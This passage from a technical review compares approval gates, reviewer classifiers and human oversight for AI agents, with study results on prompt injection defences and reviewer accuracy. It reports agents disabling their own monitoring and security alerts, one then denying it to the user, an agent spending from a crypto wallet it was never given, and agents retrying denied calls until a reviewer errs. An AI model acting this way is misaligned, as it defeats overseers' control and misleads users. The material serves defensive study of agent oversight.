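| SecAlign (trains the model to ignore instructions in data) | 3.46% | 83.35% | 88.66% |
| Tool filter | 0.95% | 67.17% | 71.13% |
| PIGuard | 0.52% | 22.34% | 46.39% |

PROVISO completed many more tasks than the tool filter and stopped slightly more attacks. Without attacks, it trailed SecAlign by one point, or a single task.

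Yan and colleagues didn't test PROVISO against attacks adapted to it, which is a serious gap because PIGuard also looked excellent until someone ran such a test. Ma and colleagues found that adaptive attacks generally work better on defences with a learned component, and PROVISO's controller is learned. The other serious limitation is that the method requires running both attempts in a copy of the environment that the harness can restore, and training the controller separately for each setting.

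### How much work needs no approval

Stopping attacks by asking a person about every write also works, if the person always answers correctly. The cost is the number of questions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured it as the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals:

```
TCR@k = (tasks completed with k approvals or fewer) / (all tasks)
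```

TCR@0 is the share that the agent completes with no approval at all. They compared four agents on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | When it needs approval | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | For every consequential call | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | For consequential calls that break the policy | 35.5% |
| FIDES | The same, but it can keep untrusted text out of the model's context | 50.1% |
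| PRUDENTIA | The same, and the model knows the policy and plans around it | 59.1% |

The basic agent resembles the shop's gated design, so about a quarter of these tasks needed no consequential action. The other three agents use information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and passes the label on to anything derived from that data. Data with any untrusted source is labeled untrusted, and data with any secret source is labeled secret.

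The harness lets a consequential call proceed without approval in two cases. The first is when the model decided on the call before any untrusted text entered its context. The second is when the call sends data out and everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it. In the shop, the second rule would let `fetch_url` send order details to the shop's own server but not to a stranger's, without needing a fixed list of sites. The refund would still need approval, because the agent has to read the ticket, which is untrusted text, before deciding.

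PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve data instead of actions. If an email contains ten tasks, an ordinary agent that reads it would need ten approvals to carry them out. With PRUDENTIA, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent then treats its contents as the user's own instructions. This saves nine interruptions, but the user has to read the email carefully, because endorsing it would also make the agent trust any planted eleventh task.

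No attack could succeed in these experiments, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would reject every malicious request. The figures measure how many decisions an agent can make without a reviewer, but not how good the reviewer's decisions are. Kolluri and colleagues also say that information-flow control can replace human approval only as a security measure, because it doesn't catch every error the model makes.

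### Exceeding limits without an attacker

Agents can exceed their privileges even without hostile input, as incidents that OpenAI published in October 2026 show. Ji and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen.

An OpenAI agent repairing a testing system switched off alerts to the security team. It took an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search of the company's chat history as a reason to do so. Another agent removed a monitoring component while moving a program to match a reference version, then told the user that it hadn't. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that OpenAI also found several agents launching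 software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI hasn't established whether the models were overzealous or tend to evade monitoring.

In June, an agent under test paid for something it needed with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. The agent had found the wallet's details publicly available and reasoned that this made them fair to use. OpenAI identified the incident only in September, according to the Romanian news site Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată în criptomonede*.

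Given these cases, the developer's list of credentials should include any that the agent might come across, since an approval gate on the shop's own payment tool doesn't restrict what the agent does with credentials for another account. The list of possible effects should include changes to safeguards, such as alert settings, approval rules and logging. The shop's support agent can't edit any of these, but the coding agent that works on its refund software could delete the code that reports unusual refunds if that code is in the same project. To catch this, whoever reviews the pull request would have to notice a few deleted lines.

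## How well people review proposed actions

Researchers have tested how often people who oversee agents catch mistakes like the missed restocking fee. In most of the experiments, the overseers failed to catch a large share of the mistakes.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default for most Claude Code users, and the largest experiment supported that decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

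The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews calls in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Crossing the two sets of decisions gives this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

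The testers stopped 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, and nearly 15% of the commands it blocked. If the testers had served as a second check behind the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% of the early ones and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. But testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start, so the drop doesn't prove that each person became less careful.

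The 13.6% may not hold in other settings. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer whose own database is at risk might review actions more carefully. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. That could have made them more careful than usual, or led them to assume that nothing in a test environment was dangerous.

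Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying a month earlier, before the company published any data, that the main risks in auto mode were "far lower than the average human reviewer." The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they suited the classifier. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

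These objections mostly weaken the comparison with the classifier. They do less to explain why 910 people approved a command meant to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic also found that, in real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't asked for was more than twice as common with manual approval as with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between users may account for part of the gap.

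### What users do with the prompts

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Many also turn off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand as of June 2026. This includes 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter such as `python`, which has much the same effect. The share with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

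OpenAI saw similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets the agent start an unrestricted copy of itself. Trębacz and colleagues argue that requiring approval creates its own risks, because frustrated users remove the sandbox, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand.

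Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it took too long to read or contained too much information. One said that following it too closely turned them from a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that missing or uninformative user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files, as with `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A few reports fall into both groups. The collection includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often unreviewed agents cause harm.

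### Why the approval rate says little about safety

People may well approve prompts without reading them, but the 97% approval rate doesn't prove it. Most prompts are harmless, so the rate would be almost the same if people read every one carefully.

The share of prompts that are dangerous is unknown and surely differs between projects. If it is 1 in 1,000, then 100 of every 100,000 prompts are dangerous, and users who catch 13.6% of them refuse about 14. But users refuse 3% of all prompts, or 3,000, so more than 99% of their refusals are of prompts that aren't dangerous. In those cases, the agent may have picked the wrong folder, or the user may have changed their mind.

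Keeping those other refusals fixed at 2,986, the approval rate barely depends on how good the reviewer is:

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused | All prompts refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches no dangerous commands | 0 | 2,986 | 97.01% |
| Catches 13.6% | 14 | 3,000 | 97.00% |
| Catches all of them | 100 | 3,086 | 96.91% |

The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and a useless one differ by a tenth of a percentage point. Judged by approval rate, OpenAI's automatic reviewer would look even more careless than human reviewers, since it approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

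A shop could measure how well its staff review refunds by copying the tester study's method. It could add a few wrong proposals to the queue, such as a full refund where the fee applies, make sure the payment software ignores them, and count how many the staff refuse.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. This gap has at least five possible explanations. One is that people think hard about a few large decisions and click through many small ones. If so, a harness should ask for approval rarely and cover a lot in each request.

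Users reject plans for different reasons. According to Anthropic's documentation, the plan dialog has more than one option for approving a plan but only one for rejecting it, "No, keep planning", after which the user tells the agent what to change. A user who wants a different library therefore counts as rejecting the plan, just like one who noticed that it would delete customer data.

Users generally enter plan mode on purpose, to look at the approach before any edits, whereas permission prompts interrupt people who want to get on with their work.

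The two kinds of request also give the user different amounts of information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, plans and diffs give the most, while the typical prompt is a raw command on a single line. People may reject plans more often simply because plans are easier to understand.

Finally, a plan contains more to disagree with. If a plan makes 16 independent choices and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. That would produce the whole gap even if users paid no more attention to plans. Real choices aren't independent and plans vary in length, but the two percentages alone are still weak evidence of extra attention.

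*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested more directly whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Depending on their group, they could edit the agent's plan, intervene while it carried the plan out, do both, or do neither. The researchers scored how well each person's trust in a plan matched its quality. The groups' average scores were between 0.75 and 0.97 on the three tasks with perfect plans, but between 0.03 and 0.27 on the three with flawed plans, so most people trusted the flawed plans.

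Letting people edit the plans helped on one task whose plan was badly flawed, but it lowered the average quality of the three perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Reviewing the plan at the start also can't catch mistakes that come later. In one task, the plan was correct but the agent tended to pick the wrong itinerary while carrying it out. People who could intervene during execution got the right result in 22–23% of cases, compared with 3–6% for those who couldn't.

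The opposite extreme, a single check at the end, also has problems. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared it with checks at intermediate points, chosen by a model that weighs time spent checking against time lost redoing work. Forty-eight people tried both. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The experiment measured time rather than harm prevented, but it suggests that the number of checks should depend on how much work one mistake would spoil. For the shop's coding agent, that might mean one review of the plan and another before the change goes live.

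### Experiments with other kinds of agent

Most people who will supervise agents aren't programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond that, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

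One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the ten actions that a model passed on, which included all seven excessive ones. The last group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when shown | Excessive actions stopped overall |
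|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| A model decides what to ask about | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

The rules protected people least because most rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually approved the action when the agent asked. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already taken precautions. The groups aren't entirely comparable, because the people with rules saw only the actions their rules sent to them, and Yan assigned all the late recruits to that group.

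The figures also depend on which actions count as excessive. In the group that saw every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might want. Without that action, the group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. Even so, about a third of the group let the agent read private messages, and the same proportion let it delete the timesheet.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied whether people notice that an attacker has taken control of their agent. The 303 participants each completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent that had read a hidden instruction in one of the CVs. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether anything had seemed unusual. The share who said yes or weren't sure was 8.6% among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 20.0% among those who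 saw a reminder next to every reply, and 25.0% among those who got an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious.

Before the tasks, about three quarters of the participants said they were confident of spotting problems with AI, but only 2.7% went on to describe the attack correctly. People with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others in all three conditions, though the difference amounts to a handful of people. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the effect of the alerts needs confirmation. The participants were trying to finish a task and had not been told to look for attacks, which is realistic for many users but not for someone whose job is to review refunds.

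In one experiment, supervising an agent helped people avoid dark patterns, which are website designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people each did eight online tasks alone and watched recordings, which they could stop, of an agent doing eight others. They avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four, and less often for two. For example, 80% avoided a harmful default setting when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone.

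They achieved this mostly by being cautious. Many stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They recognised fewer of the dark patterns than when they worked alone, because they looked mainly at what the agent had selected. Stopping had no downside for them in the experiment, and people with work to finish might stop less readily.

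A better display doesn't necessarily make people's reviews more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that works in a web browser. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan and take over the browser, yet the final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident in the wrong answer. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

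The share of bad requests that people stop varies widely between experiments. The paid testers stopped 13.6%, Yan's first group stopped 60%, and participants in Hossain and colleagues' study stopped between 45% and 76%, depending on the screen. One likely reason is that bad requests were more common in some experiments. Seven of the 18 actions Yan's participants saw were excessive, and half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, so people soon learned to expect them. The testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could run to more than 50 prompts. Their shell commands were also harder to read than a prompt like "buy a $25 lounge pass". But real requests are mostly harmless, as the testers' were, and Hossain and colleagues expect people who rarely see a violation to get used to approving.

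### Habituation to security warnings

Computer security researchers studied the same problem long before agents existed. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which users heeded permission warnings much less as the weeks passed. When the warnings kept changing in appearance, the decline was much slower, and users still heeded them at a high rate at the end.

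In a later experiment, reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) showed people frequent notifications unrelated to security, followed by a single security warning they had never seen before. People who had become habituated to the notifications, meaning they had stopped responding to them after seeing so many, paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it. The effect was stronger the more the warning looked like the notifications, and fatigue didn't explain it.

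Permission prompts for listing a folder and for deleting one usually appear in the same box with the same buttons, so approving the first kind all day may train people to approve the second. "Approval fatigue" probably covers both this habit and ordinary tiredness. Rest might help a tired reviewer, but it wouldn't do much for one who has learned that the prompts never matter.

### What makes review more effective

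**Fewer requests.** The drop from 17% to 5% in the tester study can show when it pays to ask less. Suppose an agent generates 200 requests in a session, with the dangerous ones spread evenly, and the user catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the harness asks about everything, the user stops 8% of the dangerous requests:

```
(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%
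```

If the harness asks only about the 50 requests that look riskiest, and these include 70% of the dangerous ones, the user stops 70% × 17%, or about 12%, of the dangerous requests. The other 30% run without review, but the user still stops more dangerous requests in total. This holds as long as the 50 include more than 47% of the dangerous requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion with a model of a reviewer who gets tired, in which sending the reviewer more actions can make the system less safe. Both results come from calculation rather than from observing reviewers.

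In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts were no more careful than those who saw 18. Both numbers may be too small for habituation to matter, but the result suggests that a short list of well-chosen questions doesn't guarantee good answers.

The best approval requests to remove are those the harness can settle without a person. In Trębacz and colleagues' example of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where an agent's data came from. When it blocked every action that broke the user's restriction or that it couldn't verify, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, with no person involved. They suggest asking a person only when evidence is missing, and stating what is missing.

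In Hossain and colleagues' comparison of approval screens, the ones that reduced unsafe approvals also helped people understand the request. On questions about the request, participants scored 57% with a short description and 82% with the most complete screen. For a command such as `python3 setup.py`, a screen that shows the exact change would have to include what the script does, since the command alone shows almost nothing.

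Risky requests should also look different from routine ones. A harness could show deletions and payments on a separate screen, and ask the reviewer to type the amount of a payment instead of pressing the usual button. The warning studies suggest this would help, but designers would have to reserve the screen for rare cases, or people would get used to it too.

Reviewers need enough time for each decision. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each one when they had to approve everything. The median was 33 seconds with the best of Hossain and colleagues' screens, which people found more tiring than the short description. At that rate, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, more than a programmer will spend in an ordinary session. Forty refund proposals would take 22 minutes, which is a reasonable part of someone's working day. This is a strong practical argument for the terminal design,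 because a proposal can wait in a queue for a person who has set time aside, while a paused agent often has an impatient user at the screen.

Li and colleagues' participants often overlooked the attack because they were concentrating on the task, and a developer waiting for an agent to finish is in the same position. The reviewer should preferably be someone who has the authority to refuse the action, doesn't need it to go ahead, and won't be blamed for the delay. In the shop, a support lead with no target for closing tickets would be a better choice than the colleague trying to clear the queue. None of these experiments tested professional reviewers in that role, so the shop would still need its planted refunds to find out how well the lead does.

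Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 26 will require organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties would cover an agent that screens CVs, but probably not one that proposes refunds for headphones.

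## Models as reviewers

Claude Code and Codex can both hand approval requests to a second model instead of the user. The approval gate stays where it was, and the harness still holds the call until it gets an answer:

```python
def review_gate(call, history):
    verdict = reviewer(visible(history), call)   # a second model
    if verdict.allow:
        return execute(call)
    if too_many_denials(history):
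        return stop()                            # back to the user
    return "Denied: " + verdict.reason           # the agent reads this
```

Trębacz and colleagues argue against having the agent check its own calls. Training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. A separate reviewer has only one job, and the company can test and improve it without changing the agent.

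The two products differ in which calls reach the reviewer, what input it receives, and how many denials stop the agent.

### Auto mode, step by step

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, and sends most other calls to a model that Anthropic calls the classifier. When the agent wants to run a shell command, the following happens:

1. Claude Code puts together a shortened transcript. It contains the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups, and `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the project. It leaves out the agent's own prose and everything the tools returned.
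2. The classifier reads the transcript and answers with a single token, block or allow. Its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
3. If the answer is "allow", the command runs. If it is "block", the classifier reads the same input again with a different final instruction and reasons before it decides. The second pass costs little extra to read, because the server can reuse its processing of the first.
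4. If the second answer is also "block", the command doesn't run and the agent gets a reason.

These are the inputs for the requests that Claude Code itself sends. Anthropic says that in many current sessions its servers do the review as part of the main model's request.

The classifier checks a call against a list of rules, then a list of exceptions, and then determines whether the user authorised it. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and getting around other people's review. A request that is only related to the action doesn't count as authorisation. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this, because the job might belong to someone else.

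The user can override many of the rules, but only with a specific instruction. "You can force-push" (overwrite a branch's shared history) is too general to lift the block. Naming the branch can lift it, normally for only one push. If the user says "don't push", that blocks the push even where the rules would allow it. Such a restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must hold.

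If the server gives no verdict on a call, Claude Code denies it.

### Auto-review, step by step

Codex starts from the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a change of reviewer that leaves the sandbox's limits as they were:

1. When the agent needs something the sandbox forbids, it asks for approval. Calls to outside tools also need approval if their labels or settings require it.
2. Codex sends the request to the reviewer, which is itself a Codex agent, along with a compact transcript. The transcript includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning.
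3. The reviewer can look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does.
4. It approves or denies the request and gives its rationale.

Codex's reviewer does not review actions inside the sandbox, so it misses any harm they cause there. If a shell command would delete the wrong files in the project folder, auto mode would send it to the classifier, but Codex would run it without review.

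Auto-review also does not protect users who switch it off. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. According to Sottiaux, this most commonly happened when the user had given Codex full access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review running. The model tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to use it for temporary files, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

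### Why the reviewers read different things

Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the action. It also removes tool results because planted instructions enter the conversation through them. The classifier can usually judge an action without seeing these results. For example, sending passwords to an unknown server is wrong whatever text prompted it.

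Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When shown only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the agent deletes job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a query or made it up.

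OpenAI gives a fuller explanation for separating the two models than for showing the reviewer tool outputs. But the reviewer has to weigh the user's intent, the environment and the likely impact, and facts about the environment mostly appear in those outputs. However, any hostile text in the outputs can then reach the reviewer too.

The shop could put either kind of reviewer in front of `issue_refund`. The customer's ticket and the policy page both reach the agent as tool results, so a reviewer with auto mode's inputs would see a request to pay €120 for order 4417 but not know about the restocking fee. A reviewer with Auto-review's inputs might have the policy text and notice the mistake. It would also have the customer's ticket, including any false claim that staff had waived the fee.

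Anthropic has since added facts to the classifier's input that its own harness collects. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and includes what would be lost. The input also shows whether the destination of a push is public or private. These additions supply some of the missing context without exposing the classifier to text from a web page.

### After a denial

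The agent receives a reviewer model's denial as a tool result, just as it does a person's refusal. In most Claude Code sessions, the only reason given is now the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Codex returns the reviewer's rationale and instructs the agent not to seek the same outcome by another route. The agent has to find a materially safer way or stop and ask.

Without a limit, an agent could keep trying until the reviewer made a mistake. If a reviewer missed 17% of dangerous calls and its mistakes were independent, an agent that tried three times would get one through 43% of the time:

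```
1 − 0.83³ = 43%
```

Mistakes on similar calls probably aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Second limit | 20 in a session | 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| What happens at the limit | Claude Code asks the user about each action again, until the user approves one | Codex ends the turn |
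| How the user can overrule a denial | Approve the blocked action from a list, so that the agent may retry it | Approve one exact action for one retry, which the reviewer can still deny |

The second limit matters because a single approved call resets the count of denials in a row.

Claude Code used to end an unattended process when it reached the limit on denials. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent now keeps working, so a developer who runs Claude Code overnight shouldn't count on repeated denials to stop it.

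### What the two companies measured

Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, which the company treated as harmless, and on 52 real cases where the agent had overreached. In these cases, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

| | Ordinary calls blocked, of 10,000 | Overreaching actions missed, of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
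| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning stage cuts needless blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine misses. The usual 95% range for a proportion (the Wilson interval) shows how little such a sample settles:

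```
p = 9/52 = 17.3%,  n = 52,  z = 1.96

      p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² )
      ------------------------------------  =  9.4% to 29.7%
                   1 + z²/n
```

The true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these 52 cases to tune the fast filter and to compare what the classifier should read, so the result is probably somewhat better than it would be on new cases. The cases also can't include overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so the current rate may differ.

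OpenAI's main figures describe workload. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company:

| Actions | Number |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions. Three actions did interrupt someone, and OpenAI's claim of roughly 200 times fewer stops is based on that difference. The snapshot doesn't show whether any of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

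OpenAI used mostly synthetic tests to measure how often Auto-review denies actions it should deny. It denied 90.3% of cases in which an agent overreached, such as by transferring data or weakening security without being asked. It denied 99.3% of prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the second figure to 90.2%, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the additional actions it missed weren't serious enough to block.

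OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% aren't directly comparable, because one test set was synthetic and the other came from real sessions. The classifier's own miss rate varies just as much between tests. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 11% of the commands in the study of 1,053 testers.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, further tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

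### Injection tests that Anthropic paid for

The only direct comparison between the two products comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned. Anthropic published the results in August 2026, in the article announcing auto mode as the default. Trajectory Labs built 72 prompt injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per setup:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
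|---|---|
| Claude models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The test therefore gives much more evidence about the models than about the classifier, though Anthropic presents the result as a win for auto mode. Codex with Auto-review reduced successful attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69%, a much larger effect than auto mode's, though the sandbox may account for part of it.

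The result of zero successes in 720 attempts is also less precise than it looks, because ten runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. If each of the 72 scenarios is counted only once, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, without the protections in each company's browser extension. It tested the versions available on 17 July, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published. No comparable test has appeared alongside the newer version.

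### Independent tests since August

Two research groups outside the companies have since tested auto mode, and both found more gaps than Anthropic's comparison with human reviewers would suggest.

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested which calls a defence would allow if the agent proposed them, rather than observing what the agent did. For each of the 97 ordinary tasks in *AgentDojo*, they generated calls that the task didn't need. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment. The same tool could also redirect a different payment to a stranger, so they tested whether each defence would allow that call. They weighted each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that involves other people or money.

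With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions in every case, the results were:

| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | none |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 35.1 points |
| Auto mode | 30.1% | 3.4 points |

Auto mode allowed about three times as much as the others. A list of the tool names each task needs, with no check on the arguments, scored 35.5%, not much worse than auto mode. Auto mode also blocked less legitimate work than most, refusing at most 8 of the 316 calls that the tasks were entitled to make. But Progent, which writes a policy for each task and tightens it as results arrive, caused no tasks to fail, so getting work done doesn't necessarily require auto mode's leniency.

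Anthropic designed auto mode to stop destructive, irreversible or outward-facing actions, and many of the unneeded calls did not fit any of these categories. The researchers could also score auto mode only on calls that the agent issued when told to, a smaller set than they used for the other defences.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested whether a reviewer can judge a shell command from its text. Their example is `make clean && make`, a command for clearing out old build files and rebuilding a program. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command removes the build folder in one project and the source code in another.

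The Caper system has the reviewer decide after the command has run. Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command with the network off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. The reviewer gets this record as a short report along with the user's task. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result without running the command again. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

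Wu and colleagues used 682 coding tasks from a benchmark called SABER, and 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run also destroys a file:

| Setup | Harm in SABER tasks | Harm in hidden-damage tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% |

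The second and third rows make the fairest comparison because only the reviewer's method differed. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so 14.8% isn't the rate a Claude Code user would get. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and each setup ran each task once.

A stricter reviewer wouldn't have solved the problem. Each hidden-damage task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. When the researchers gave their reviewer the whole conversation without the report, harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them.

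Reviewing took about three seconds per command, about the same with or without the report. The method can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so it suits a coding agent better than an agent that issues refunds. Wu and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who knew how it worked. They also left out Auto-review, because with the default sandbox most of the harmful actions in their tests would never have reached its reviewer.

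### Checks compiled from a written policy

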